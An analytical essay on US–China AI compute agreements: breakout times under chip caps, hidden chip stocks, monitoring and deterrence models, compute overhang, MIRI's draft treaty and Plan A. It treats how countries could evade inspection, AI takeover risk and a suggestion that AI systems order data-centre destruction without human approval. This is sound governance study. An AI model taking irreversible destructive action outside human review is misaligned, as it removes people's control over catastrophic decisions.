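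China might even have finished before a single American laboratory that kept serving its customers. Using two-thirds of 2 million H100e, China would have finished almost four months before OpenAI using the half of its end-of-2025 chips that went to research. OpenAI was quadrupling its compute every year at the time, so the result would probably be different now.

China's advantage from central direction lasts only until the American government does the same. A country with a tenth of its rival's chips can match it only by redirecting ten times as large a share, so even if China used every chip, the United States could keep pace by redirecting 10%. If both countries raised their shares from 25% to 67%, the United States would again be using ten times as many chips as China, but its head start would fall from 521 to 195 days because both runs would be shorter.

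The United States would have few owners to deal with, since five companies own most of the chips in Epoch AI's count. These companies would resist giving up chips that serve paying customers, but redirecting half of the American stock would interrupt that business for only about a month. Redirecting half of the Chinese stock would take chips from Chinese companies for more than nine months.

Gathering the chips could also take China longer. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China begins concentrating its compute in 2026 and nearly finishes in 2027, which the project considered fast. China's stock mixes Huawei chips, older Nvidia chips and smuggled ones, which developers cannot easily combine in one training run. A government that wanted a high m would have to begin long before the breakout, and inspectors would be able to see so many chips being moved to a few sites.

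### Hidden chips

Chips that a country hides from inspectors add to its reserve in full, because it can put all of them on the forbidden run. If H is the hidden stock in H100e,

T = C ÷ ((N × m + H) × s)

In one branch of the Plan A scenario, published by the AI Futures Project in 2026, China secretly keeps about 500,000 H100e out of about 200 million worldwide. A supplement to the scenario, quoted by a reader in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, estimates that a well-run Chinese effort begun a year before the agreement could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100e. The project would still have to avoid discovery afterwards.

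The next table shows how much 500,000 hidden H100e would help a country under different caps, assuming it redirects 25% of its declared chips in each case.

| Declared national stock | Hidden chips relative to it | Breakout time without them | With them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million H100e | 0.5% | 11.6 days | 11.3 days |
| 20 million | 2.5% | 58 days | 53 days |
| 10 million | 5% | 116 days | 96 days |
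| 2 million | 25% | 579 days | 289 days |
| 1 million | 50% | 1,157 days | 386 days |

A hidden stock of 500,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) shortens the breakout time more when the national cap is low. It saves a few hours under a cap of 100 million H100e, but halves the breakout time at 2 million and cuts it by two-thirds at 1 million. A low cap also leaves the other country with fewer chips to respond with. If both countries were capped at 2 million H100e, the honest country's reserve would be 500,000, the same size as the hidden stock. In the Plan A scenario, by contrast, companies openly use about 100 million H100e for AI research, 200 times as many as the secret project has.

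The AI Futures Project therefore estimates in its scenario that the secret project has less than a 10% chance of both staying undetected and advancing quickly, as it would need to do to succeed. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that China might consider the agreement a success even if the secret project failed, because the agreement would have slowed the United States in the meantime.

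Scher and colleagues judge hidden chips by their absolute number, not their share of the world's stock. This makes sense if superintelligence would be a catastrophe whoever built it. A hidden stock of 500,000 H100e could complete 10²⁸ FLOP in 579 days under any cap, and could pass their own limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than an hour and a half. Someone mainly worried about a rival getting ahead should care more about the share, and would find hidden chips less alarming if there were many declared ones. The two concerns lead to different caps, because a higher cap makes cheating less useful but shortens the time every country would need to break out openly.

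China may already have more chips that inspectors would struggle to find than the scenario assumes. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e would be enough to complete the example run in 438 days, if China could use all of them together. The run would take 998 days with the lower estimate and 181 days with the upper one. But the government does not hold these chips in a secret reserve, so it would first have to find many of the buyers itself. Journalists found dozens of Chinese vendors selling the chips, and one vendor said that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time.

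Smuggling also gives a rough idea of how much inspectors might miss. Epoch AI assumes that only about a quarter of diverted chips have been detected, with a range from 10% to 80%. Catching a smuggler often exposes earlier shipments, so investigators learn of more chips than they intercept. Such discoveries would help an inspectorate estimate the size of a hidden stock, but they would come too late if the country had already finished its training run.

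Satellites would probably find a hidden stock of 500,000 H100e at a single site, but might miss it if it were split among several smaller ones. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI as saying that obscure sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of compute. At one kilowatt per H100e, five 100-megawatt sites would hold the whole stock. Chinese chips need about 2.5 times as much power, so they would require about 13 such sites.

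### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats the forbidden model as new, but a country could instead continue training its best existing model. The largest existing run probably used about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in the United States and 5 × 10²⁶ in China. If all of that training counted towards 10²⁸ FLOP, the United States would need another 29 days and China another 550. Earlier training rarely carries over fully, but existing models shorten the American breakout by a larger proportion than the Chinese one. Rules that made countries delete their largest models would remove this advantage, though inspectors could hardly be sure that no one had kept a copy.

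Theft could make the number of chips almost irrelevant, because a finished model is a file of parameters, and a country that stole the file would have the forbidden model without training it. Forethought expects that a country training past the limit would send copies of its model and methods elsewhere as it went, in case its rival destroyed the data centres.

Destroying data centres would also change N during the breakout. Under Plan A, each country could destroy most of the other's working data centres if it detected a violation. By 2040 the United States would have 35% of the world's compute and China 20%. Of the chips in "cold storage", which neither side could destroy, the United States would have 80% and China 8%. The American advantage would therefore be less than 2 to 1 before the destruction and 10 to 1 afterwards. Forethought doubts that either government would destroy the other's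 data centres, since both would lose most of their compute.

More efficient training methods shorten breakout time just as more chips do. With methods 3.2 times as efficient as China's, as in one of the earlier estimates, the United States would need 18 days to match a model that took China 579 days. This advantage in methods would disappear if the agreement made both countries publish their research. But publication creates another risk under Plan A, which requires companies to disclose new methods and has an international body decide which ones are too dangerous to use. A country that left the agreement could use the forbidden methods immediately. A method that made training ten times as efficient would cut China's breakout time from 579 days to 58.

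A country facing a very long run might also do better to wait. Suppose methods improve threefold a year and the aim is a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁸ FLOP today. China would finish soonest by waiting 184 days and then training for 332, which would take 517 days instead of the 579 needed if it started at once. If chip stocks were halved, it would do best to wait 415 days, and would finish after 747 days instead of 1,157. The United States, with its much shorter run, would gain nothing by waiting. On these assumptions, halving stocks would lengthen the American head start from 459 to 631 days, far less than double. If the agreement had stopped research on training methods, the improvement might be slower and the result closer to the simple formula.

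Finally, the American lead in capability would probably be shorter than the 521-day head start under a freeze, because that head start is for completing a particular training run, and capability depends on more than one run. In the formula, ten times as many chips finish a run ten times as fast. In Gan's model, research has diminishing returns, so ten times as much compute advances capability only about 3.2 times as fast. The AI Futures Project puts the figure at about five for a period in which AI systems do most of the research, according to Forethought. The follower in Gan's model also gets 81% of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader, and no limit on chips would stop that spread.

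## What growing chip stocks do to breakout time during an agreement

The breakout times above assume that chip stocks stay constant. A per-run ceiling alone lets both countries keep adding chips, which makes a later breakout faster. The table shows how the breakout time for the example run of 10²⁸ FLOP changes if the two countries' stocks start at 20 million and 2 million H100e and grow 2.5-fold a year.

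| Years since the agreement | US breakout time | China's breakout time | US head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58 days | 579 days | 521 days |
| 1 | 23 days | 231 days | 208 days |
| 2 | 9 days | 93 days | 83 days |
| 3 | 4 days | 37 days | 33 days |

After three years, the United States still has ten times as many chips as China, but its head start has fallen from 17 months to about one month. China now has 4 days to notice an American breakout, down from 58.

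Researchers call this kind of unused capacity a compute overhang. *Cruxes for overhang*, an early essay from AI Impacts, defines it as how much leading laboratories could quickly improve their systems, especially by training with more compute, if they wanted to and the rules allowed it. Suppose the ceiling is 10²⁷ FLOP and each country uses a quarter of its chips for 90 days. Today, the United States could complete a run about 16 times the ceiling, and China one about 1.6 times the ceiling. After three years of growth in chip stocks, these multiples would be about 240 and 24.

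An overhang causes a jump in capability only if the limit ends suddenly or someone evades it, and developers can then catch up to where they would have been without it. A limit could end suddenly because it expires, a court strikes it down or a rival's progress alarms the government. Developers would probably not catch up completely. AI Impacts points out that a run of 10²⁸ FLOP goes better if the developer did one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. Governments could reduce the jump by raising the limit gradually instead of removing it all at once.

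### A halted leader and an advancing follower

Gan's model of November 2026 describes how an overhang affects the time a country has to respond. It measures capability on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0, AI can automate machine-learning engineering, and at 1 it surpasses human scientists in every field. A leader at full speed needs 18 months to get from 0 to 1. The follower starts six months behind and advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning knowledge that reaches it from the leader. In the simplest version,

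follower's progress per month = a + δ × G

Here a is the speed of the follower's own research, G is the gap in capability and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. If the leader halts, the gap begins to shrink. Diffusion then slows, because the follower has less left to learn from the leader, while the follower's own research continues at the same speed. If the gap was G₀ when the leader halted, the catch-up time is

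T* = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ, where u = δ × G₀ ÷ a

The ratio u is progress from diffusion divided by progress from the follower's own research at the moment of the halt. For a six-month lead, u is about 3.9 and δ is about 0.13 a month, so the follower closes the gap in ln(1 + 3.9)/0.13, or about 12 months. It closes more than two-thirds of the gap in the first six months and the rest in the next six.

The 12-month catch-up time is an assumption. Gan took it and the lead from the AI Futures Project's judgement, then calculated u and δ from them. A u of 3.9 means that diffusion supplies 80% of the follower's progress at first. With the same catch-up time, diffusion would have to supply 94% if the lead were four months and 58% if it were eight. Nobody has measured this share directly.

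The formula also implies that the leader could gain about 0.6 months by cutting the follower's own research by 10%, for instance through export controls. Cutting diffusion by 10%, through better security at the leader's laboratories, would gain about the same. For larger changes Gan uses the full model, in which halving diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months.

### How compute growth shortens the catch-up time

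In the full model, compute doubles every six months. Research speed grows with the square root of compute, so research speed doubles every year. During an agreed pause, both countries stop improving their AI but keep installing chips. A follower that breaks out later starts from the same capability with more compute, so it needs less time to catch up.

| Months into the pause | Catch-up time after a secret breakout |
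|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months |
| 6 | 10.25 months |
| 12 | 8.61 months |
| 18 | 7.10 months |
| 24 | 5.74 months |

After two years the follower's own research is four times as fast, but its catch-up time has only halved, because more chips do not speed up diffusion. The gap in capability stays the same throughout, so comparing only the two countries' best models would not reveal the change.

Compute that doubles every six months grows fourfold a year, faster than recent chip sales have grown. Gan does not report a case with 2.5-fold growth, but the same method can be used for one.

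### When monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth

Gan treats the catch-up time, less any time the leader needs to restart, as the leader's response window. Whether an agreement can last then depends on what each country stands to gain. The main example uses these payoffs, in arbitrary units:

| Outcome | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Both pause | 2.5 each |
| Both race | 1.0 each |
| One breaks out and the other does not respond | 3.2 for the country that breaks out, 0.6 for the other |

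The payoffs combine the value of surviving, the value of controlling the technology, the risk of catastrophe and the cost of development. The assumed risk is 10% if both countries pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do.

Monitoring exposes a secret breakout at an average rate of m findings a month. If the other country finds out within its response window of w months, it restarts its own programme, and both countries end up with the payoff from racing. A country has no reason to break out if

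m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) ÷ (2.5 − 1.0)] ÷ w = 0.383 ÷ w

A shorter window therefore requires more monitoring. But monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27 × m, and neither will accept a reduction larger than the 1.5 it gains by pausing instead of racing, so m can be at most 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.0556 findings a month. The required monitoring reaches this maximum at a critical window of 0.383 ÷ 0.0556 = 6.89 months.

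Deterrence requires 0.0319 findings a month at the start of the pause. The required rate rises to 0.0539 by month 18, just below the maximum, and to 0.0667 by month 24. The catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9, after which the countries would do better to race than to pay for enough monitoring.

Deterrence in this sense gives only weak protection. At the start of the pause, the minimum level of monitoring has a 32% chance of exposing a breakout in time. That is enough to make cheating unattractive on average, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Raising the chance of exposure to 90% would take six times as much monitoring, about 3.5 times what either country would pay for.

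The date also depends heavily on the inputs:

| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| Leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |

Gan says there is no evidence to guide the values placed on survival and control. The payoffs are also based on lower risks than those in the takeoff scenario, where a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. At 80%, the leader would rather let the follower advance than join a race, so the leader's threat to restart is not credible. Safety research during the pause makes the threat credible after 6.1 months, and the agreement then works only until month 10.4. In a milder version, where one country developing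 at full speed has a 25% chance of causing a catastrophe, cooperation is worth less to begin with and can be supported for only a few days. The model gives good reason to think that growing chip stocks shorten the response window, but it can't be used to predict how many months a real agreement would last.

### A follower with nearly as many chips

In the main example, the follower does only about as much research of its own as the leader could do with 1.7% of the leader's compute. Gan also considers followers that do research faster but are still six months behind. The first column below shows their research speed as an equivalent share of the leader's compute, calculated with the square-root rule.

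| Follower's research, as a share of the leader's compute | Initial progress from diffusion | Catch-up time at the start | Last supportable month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 81% | 12.0 months | 18.9 |
| about 7% | 61% | 9.1 months | 8.0 |
| about 18% | 41% | 7.6 months | 2.5 |
| about 50% | none | 6.0 months | never |
| 100% | none | 4.4 months | never |

By most counts, China has between a tenth and a seventh of the American chip stock. If Chinese laboratories used their chips as well as American laboratories do, China would fall between the second and third rows, and the agreement would last less than eight months. The main example may therefore overstate how long an agreement between these two countries would last.

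A follower that is six months behind the leader but has as much compute catches up in less than six months, because it repeats the leader's earlier work with more chips than the leader had at the time. Because this window is shorter, deterring the follower takes 2.7 times as much monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, the critical window would fall to 3.45 months and an agreement could begin, but by Gan's formula it would last about five months.

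The leader could also break out, and China would have to guard against that. Gan's main example gives China a fixed window of 12 months. If that window also shrinks as compute grows, and 12 months of full-speed progress would give the leader a decisive advantage, cooperation is supportable only until month 12.4.

### What a stock cap would change

Gan does not model a pause in which compute stops growing. The closest case halves the growth of the follower's research capacity, which lengthens its initial catch-up time from 12 to 13.3 months. Gan's proof that the window keeps shrinking requires the follower's research capacity to grow. This suggests that a fixed stock cap would stop the window from shrinking, but that a per-run ceiling alone would not.

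Gan's equation can be used to estimate the effect of compute growth. With no growth and everything else unchanged, the catch-up time is about 15 months, both at the start of the pause and five years later. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, and the model is refitted so that the catch-up time still starts at 12 months, cooperation is supportable until about month 27.

The allocation rule decides where the clock stops. The next table changes only China's stock, again starting from Gan's main example.

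| Allocation rule | Change in China's stock | China's catch-up time once it reaches its cap |
|---|---|---|
| Halve both | halved | about 18 months |
| Freeze, or parity at 2 million H100e | none | about 15 months |
| Add 2 million H100e to each | doubled | about 13 months |
| Parity at 10 million H100e | fivefold | about 10 months |

This calculation leaves out the American chip stock because it assumes the United States has halted, but that stock would matter for an American breakout and for the response to a Chinese one. Under the last two rules, breakout time would keep shrinking until China had filled its cap.

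The figure for parity at 10 million H100e is probably too high, because it is based on a follower with very weak research. If China's research were as fast as America's and China gained nothing from diffusion, it would catch up in about five months even with both countries' chip stocks frozen. The critical window of 6.89 months lies between these two estimates, so the model does not show whether an agreement at parity could last.

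A cap on national chip stocks would prevent growth in the capped stock from shortening breakout time, but a secret programme could still shorten it by improving its methods or adding to a hidden stock.

### Overtaking the leader without finishing first

Gan counts a breakout as successful once the follower passes the point at which the leader stopped. Passing that point matters if even a temporary lead is valuable, for example because the follower could use it to gain a military advantage, but it matters less if the decisive step is being first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

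In one calculation, the follower breaks out on the first day of a 36-month pause and the leader does nothing until the pause ends. The follower overtakes the leader after 12 months, but the leader reaches the top of the scale first, at month 39.6. Once ahead, the follower has nobody to learn from, and its own research runs at only 13% of the leader's pace at the same capability. The leader meanwhile has accumulated 64 times as much compute as it had at the start.

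This result is reassuring for the leader, but it also shows how large the overhang has become. Progress that would have taken the leader 18 months without a pause takes 3.6 months after one. People would have far less time to notice and correct problems, whichever country finished first.

### The "dry tinder" argument

Forethought's "dry tinder" objection to Plan A is that the chips built during the pause would speed up a software-driven takeoff. In such a takeoff, AI systems improve the methods used to build AI, and the better systems that result improve those methods further.

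In the Plan A scenario, the world's compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, or roughly 100-fold in total. It then grows more slowly, increasing about another 100-fold by 2040. Forethought applies the AI Futures Project's fivefold speed-up to each tenfold increase in compute. The table compares the result with Gan's square-root rule. The last two columns show the length of a takeoff that would have taken a year with 2030's compute.

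| Year the agreement fails | Compute relative to 2030 | Speed-up, fivefold rule | Speed-up, square-root rule | Takeoff, fivefold rule | Takeoff, square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times | 10 times | 2 weeks | 5 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | about 600 times | 100 times | less than a day | 4 days |

The shortest times are hard to believe. Some experiments take days or weeks however many chips a laboratory has, and researchers often need the result of one before they can design the next. The fivefold rule may be reasonable for a tenfold increase in compute, but applying it four times in a row assumes that these delays never become the main obstacle. Still, even a takeoff of several weeks would be too fast for most inspection systems.

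More countries and companies would also be able to start a takeoff. In 2030 perhaps only a few laboratories would have enough chips, but many more would have them later in the decade. Forethought argues that this makes the pause less stable, because a government that fears someone else could have superintelligence within a week has a reason to move first.

How much this matters depends on what would happen without an agreement. If an unrestricted race were already 99% likely to cause human extinction, a faster takeoff could hardly raise the risk. Forethought contrasts this with a world where a compute shortage would have prevented a software-driven takeoff and the risk of extinction was 10%. In that world, years of extra chip building could create the danger that the agreement was meant to avoid.

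But faster progress after a pause can sometimes reduce risk. Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), considers a single laboratory that pauses while its compute grows. Some of the danger comes from each month spent with powerful AI that nobody fully understands, and a laboratory that resumes with more chips gets through the most dangerous stages in less time. A pause early in the takeoff can therefore reduce the total risk even if the laboratory learns nothing while it waits, but a pause after month 12.8 increases it. The calculation assumes that the danger of each advance grows in proportion to its speed. If danger grows faster than that, as it might if safety teams could no longer keep up, the overhang could make even an early pause harmful.

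### Progress through chips or through methods

Forethought tentatively prefers an alternative, slow progress through better methods without new chips, which would keep the overhang small. The main argument for Plan A's approach is that progress through chips may produce safer AI. With plenty of compute, developers can run very large models that reason in ordinary language, which people can read and check. When compute is scarce, they have more reason to use small, efficient models that reason in "neuralese", internal numbers that people cannot read. Forethought agrees that this is a major advantage of Plan A, but points out that developers will eventually have to learn to make neuralese systems safe. In the discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one of its authors also prefers progress through compute, but only under an agreement that lets governments destroy the new chips if the agreement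 fails.

Relying on better methods would also give a secret project more to copy. To limit this, Forethought suggests tighter security, methods that work only with a lot of compute, and software designed to run badly on the chips a secret project is likely to have. The AI Futures Project sees a related problem with dismantling the chip industry, because a secret project with 100,000 chips might improve its methods for a decade and then pull ahead.

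Others in the same discussion think governments would be better at controlling chips than ideas. One commenter doubts that regulators could slow progress in methods by more than a factor of two, because companies would keep making small improvements that no agency had time to assess. Another estimates that tight limits on chip supply could delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years, even if research on methods continued.

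A fixed per-run ceiling fits neither approach well. It lets the overhang grow, as Plan A does, but it prevents developers from training larger models on the new chips, and much of the supposed safety benefit comes from that training. They could still use the chips for safety research and for longer reasoning in ordinary language. A stock cap is closer to Forethought's alternative, and developers in both countries would look for more efficient methods under it.

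Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Plan A's authors, accepts that the overhang is a drawback. He says in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2026, that a race resumed after a failed agreement could have 10 or even 100 times as much compute and would therefore go faster. This is why Plan A tries to make the growth in chips reversible.

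## Two proposals that combine the limits: the MIRI agreement and Plan A

MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025 and the AI Futures Project's Plan A of July 2026 are two of the most detailed proposals for an agreement between the United States and China. Both would set a common limit on AI development and place nearly all AI chips under inspection. MIRI's draft would stop larger training runs, for decades if necessary, and does not set each country's share of chips. Plan A would let AI keep advancing below a limit that the two countries raise together. The world's chip stock would grow about 10,000-fold, and the American share would fall from 80% to 35%.

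### The MIRI agreement: registering the chips

A ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP works only if inspectors know where the chips are. Scher and colleagues would therefore require each country to register every cluster of more than 16 H100e within 120 days and update the register every 90 days. Each entry gives the chips' location, type, number and serial numbers, and describes the links between them. Chips belong to one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together on one job. The rule also covers any cluster with more memory than 16 H100s, whatever its computing speed, so it would catch groups of slow chips with a lot of memory, such as the H20s in China, that a test of speed alone would miss.

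Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own a larger cluster. A cluster of that size would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP at half of its peak 8-bit speed.

Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely. Governments would give 14 days' notice before anyone moved registered chips, and a broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction. Gathering the chips in fewer places also makes it easier to disable them if a country breaks out of the agreement.

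The register would list far more American chips than Chinese ones, but it could embarrass China more, because Chinese companies have bought smuggled chips in lots of 200 or 300, which are large enough to need registration. Under a freeze, declaring these chips would raise China's cap. But in MIRI's draft, the number a country declares doesn't affect how many it may hold, so neither government has a reason to exaggerate. Both still have a reason to hide chips, since hidden chips would escape the rules on use.

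### No limit on national totals

The draft's articles on chips do not cap or freeze the number of chips a country may hold. Operators may keep using their chips to run existing models, and factories may keep making new ones as long as inspectors can track each chip to a registered site. Factories that inspectors cannot monitor must stop production, so China would have to admit inspectors to its chip plants to keep them running.

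The MIRI agreement's closest equivalent to a stock cap is an optional limit on total yearly chip production. The Executive Council, the agreement's governing body, could set the limit high enough for operators to replace old chips and expand modestly. The limit is meant to prevent a stockpile that would shorten breakout time. The draft does not specify who would get the new chips.

Suppose the United States has 20 million H100e, China 2 million and other countries 3 million. The council allows production of 5 million a year, and operators scrap 15% of the total, or 3.75 million. Replacing the scrapped chips leaves 1.25 million new ones. If all of these went to China, the American advantage would fall from 10:1 to about 6:1 within a year. If they all went to the United States, it would rise to 10.6:1. A production limit would therefore need an allocation rule, just as a stock cap does.

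The agreement's technical body would normally approve chip sales between members, including sales from the United States to China. But each council member can veto the body's decisions, so the American government could still block sales to China.

Moving chipmaking equipment, even within one country, requires the consent of the whole council. The United States could therefore keep advanced lithography machines out of Chinese factories, as it now tries to do through export controls, and China could block equipment for new American factories. Scher and colleagues are stricter about equipment than about chips because chips last only a few years, while a factory can supply a country long after that country has left the agreement.

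The research restrictions also cover better chip manufacturing processes and the design of faster or more efficient chips. The technical body would decide which research to ban and which to allow under monitoring. If it banned all research of this kind, Huawei could not close its gap with Nvidia, whose B200 is more than three times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 910C. The rules on chips would therefore tend to preserve the American lead in hardware, while the rules on training and research would stop the United States from using that hardware to build better models.

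### What the United States would cede, and the vetoes

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that, besides ending the American technological lead, their agreement would hurt industry and financial markets and risk leaking sensitive information through inspections. They accept these drawbacks because they consider a race to superintelligence worse.

The research ban accounts for much of the American loss. It covers methods that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or much cheaper to train, and methods for spreading a training run across unmonitored sites. Governments would also have to prevent people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. MIRI's draft would therefore rule out most of the experiments that a per-run ceiling alone would allow, and America's surplus chips would be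 useful mainly for serving more customers.

The United States would keep its shorter breakout time. If each country had a quarter of its illustrative stock, the United States could pass the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 8 minutes and China in about 83. For a run large enough to be dangerous, the US head start would be as long as under a freeze.

The United States and China are the council's only initial members. Both must consent to its decisions, and they jointly appoint the head of the technical body. China would therefore have the same formal power as the United States despite having about a tenth of the chips.

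If the two governments disagree, the existing rules stay in force. A government that came to believe larger training runs were safe could not raise the limit without the other's consent. This would probably frustrate the United States more, since it has the chips to use a higher limit immediately. A deadlock over chip production would frustrate China more, because production would remain unlimited and American companies could go on buying most of the new chips.

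The vetoes could also weaken enforcement. The draft mentions switches that would let the council disable chips remotely when inspectors cannot verify how their owners are using them. If the council acts only by consensus, a country could presumably veto disabling its own chips. The other members would then have to rely on sanctions or, as a last resort, disrupt a forbidden project themselves.

### Plan A: a shared limit and growing stocks

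Plan A gives each country the means to stop the other's chips without a council's approval. The AI Futures Project presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the plan's scenario, the agreement delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Under Plan A, the two governments would start by taking joint control of the supply of new chips and using sales records and other evidence to locate 98.5% of existing ones, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by a contributor to the plan. They would then move the chips to licensed data centres, called whitesites, which the other country's auditors could inspect. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance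 State*, the plan primarily regulates specialised AI chips such as the H100, which costs about $40,000, rather than ordinary phones and laptops.

Companies in both countries keep training models, but no model may exceed a capability ceiling. The governments raise this ceiling at the same time and rate. In the mid-2030s they pause it at about the level of the most brilliant human experts, and use models at that level to work on making superintelligence safe.

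This shared ceiling erodes the American lead much as a per-run ceiling would, and probably faster, because every company must publish its new methods. Astral Codex Ten gives the loss of this lead as one reason China might agree, since China is currently losing the race and "an enforced tie would be in their favor".

Meanwhile both countries add chips, and Forethought reports how each country's share of the world total changes. The last column combines these shares with the 10,000-fold growth in that total.

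| | Share before the deal | Share in 2040 | Growth of its stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 80% | 35% | about 4,400-fold |
| China | 8% | 20% | 25,000-fold |
| Rest of the world | 12% | 45% | 37,500-fold |

The United States reaches its new share by giving up growth, and no country has to retire chips. In 2040 the United States would have 2.3 times as much compute if it had kept its 80% share of the same total. Its compute advantage over China falls from 10:1 to 1.75:1, which Forethought rounds to 2:1. China would need 1.75 times as long as the United States to complete a forbidden training run, instead of ten times as long.

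The plan addresses a similar concern about the wider economy. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, the American economy grows by 150% a year and the Chinese one by 100%. After ten years the American economy would have grown nine times as much, and the United States could easily crush China. The plan therefore confines AI-driven industry to special economic zones that all the members monitor.

### Data centres within the rival's reach

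Plan A places American data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and Chinese data centres in Canada, next to the United States. Each country can therefore attack the other's sites quickly. Each country's chips also need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep running.

The AI Futures Project calls this arrangement mutually assured compute destruction. If the United States started a forbidden training run, China could withhold the messages and destroy the data centres in Mongolia. The United States could then do the same to the Chinese data centres in Canada.

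Each country also keeps some chips in cold storage, out of its rival's reach, with the two reserves in the old proportions. If both sides lost all their working data centres, only these reserves would remain, and the ratio would return to 80 to 8, or 10 to 1. The plan thus gives China a larger share of the chips while the agreement holds, but is meant to return China to its old share if the agreement fails.

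The ratio returns to 10 to 1 only if the destruction is almost complete. Let x be the working compute that survives worldwide, divided by the compute in cold storage, and suppose that the same fraction survives in each country. Then

US stock ÷ Chinese stock = (0.35 × x + 0.80) ÷ (0.20 × x + 0.08)

| Surviving working compute, relative to cold storage | American advantage |
|---|---|
| none | 10 to 1 |
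| one tenth | 8.4 to 1 |
| equal | 4.1 to 1 |
| ten times | 2.1 to 1 |

Forethought gives the shares of the reserve but not its size. If the reserve were as large as the world's whole stock before the deal, the working stock would be about 10,000 times the size of the reserve by 2040. Even if only one working chip in 10,000 survived, the American advantage would be about 4 to 1. It would exceed 8 to 1 only if about one in 100,000 or fewer survived.

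Switching off every chip remotely might achieve this where bombs could not, but a country that planned to cheat might secretly disable the switches first. A larger reserve would make a few surviving chips less important, but it would also leave both countries with more chips for the race that followed.

The rival would have to be able to destroy a country's chip factories and robots as well as its data centres, because a country that still had the factories and robots could rebuild quickly. Forethought concludes that carrying out the threat would mean destroying most of the physical economy.

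### Would either government carry out the threat?

If the United States cheats and China finds out, China can either destroy the American data centres and lose its own, or keep its own and join the race. Forethought compares this with nuclear deterrence, in which fear of retaliation keeps each country from attacking. Under Plan A, the same fear could keep a country from punishing a violation.

China would have a further reason not to carry out the threat, because it would go from having more than half as much compute as the United States to having a tenth as much. If China cheated, the United States would improve its relative position by carrying out the threat. The arrangement might therefore deter China more than the United States, although an American president would also face strong pressure not to sacrifice the country's industry. Forethought points out that Nvidia has already lobbied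 successfully against export controls, where much less was at stake.

Speed also matters, because a government that deliberated for a few days might act too late. Forethought suggests that reliable AI systems could order the destruction without human approval. This would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could destroy both countries' data centres before anyone checked it.

A third power at the frontier would complicate matters further. If it were Europe, some of its data centres would presumably be near the United States and others near China, so the United States could not destroy them all without Chinese help. China and Europe could also cheat together.

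*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's scenario, raises the opposite worry, that a government might carry out the threat for reasons unrelated to AI safety. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, China could gain by destroying both countries' stocks. Evidence of a violation would also be harder to interpret than a missile on a radar screen, because experts often disagree about whether an AI project is dangerous.

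According to the same critique, Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes. In the scenario's example, a Chinese company finds a promising way for models to keep learning while they work. Chinese regulators want to allow the method, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents argue and threaten each other until Xi agrees to a ban that also applies to the United States. MIRI's draft at least keeps the existing restrictions in place when the two countries cannot agree.

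One of Plan A's authors replied that the team would welcome a better procedure, and that published research combined with the threat of destruction would be better than the present situation. That may be true compared with an unrestricted race, but governments could choose a milder agreement that did not expose their economies to a rival's attack.

### Does Plan A strengthen China?

Forethought's other main objection is that the United States could end up worse off than before if the agreement collapsed. The table compares the possible outcomes.

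| Situation | American advantage in compute | American lead in methods |
|---|---|---|
| Before the deal | 10 to 1 | yes |
| The deal holds until 2040 | 1.75 to 1 | little or none |
| It collapses in 2040 without destruction | 1.75 to 1 | little or none |
| It collapses and both sides destroy nearly everything | up to 10 to 1 | little or none |

Even complete destruction would restore only the advantage in chips. China would still know the published methods and, most likely, how to make the best chips, and it could use its industrial strength to rebuild. Forethought fears that a decisive Chinese advantage would lead to a global dictatorship. It still thinks Plan A would reduce the danger of AI taking over by more than it would increase the danger of such a dictatorship, and it is looking for a version that better preserves the present balance between the two countries.

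Plan A answers that spreading AI among more companies and countries makes it harder for anyone to dominate. In 2040 neither the United States nor China would have a majority of the world's compute, so much would depend on the 45% held by other countries. If they all sided with the United States, that bloc would have four times China's compute. China would have almost twice as much as the United States if they all sided with it instead.

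How much the United States would give up also depends on what would happen without a deal. *Is it Actually a Deal?* cites China's lead in electricity, batteries and industrial robots as reason to doubt that it will stay behind in AI. The author who replied agreed that if China were catching up, it would have less reason to want an agreement and the United States would have more.

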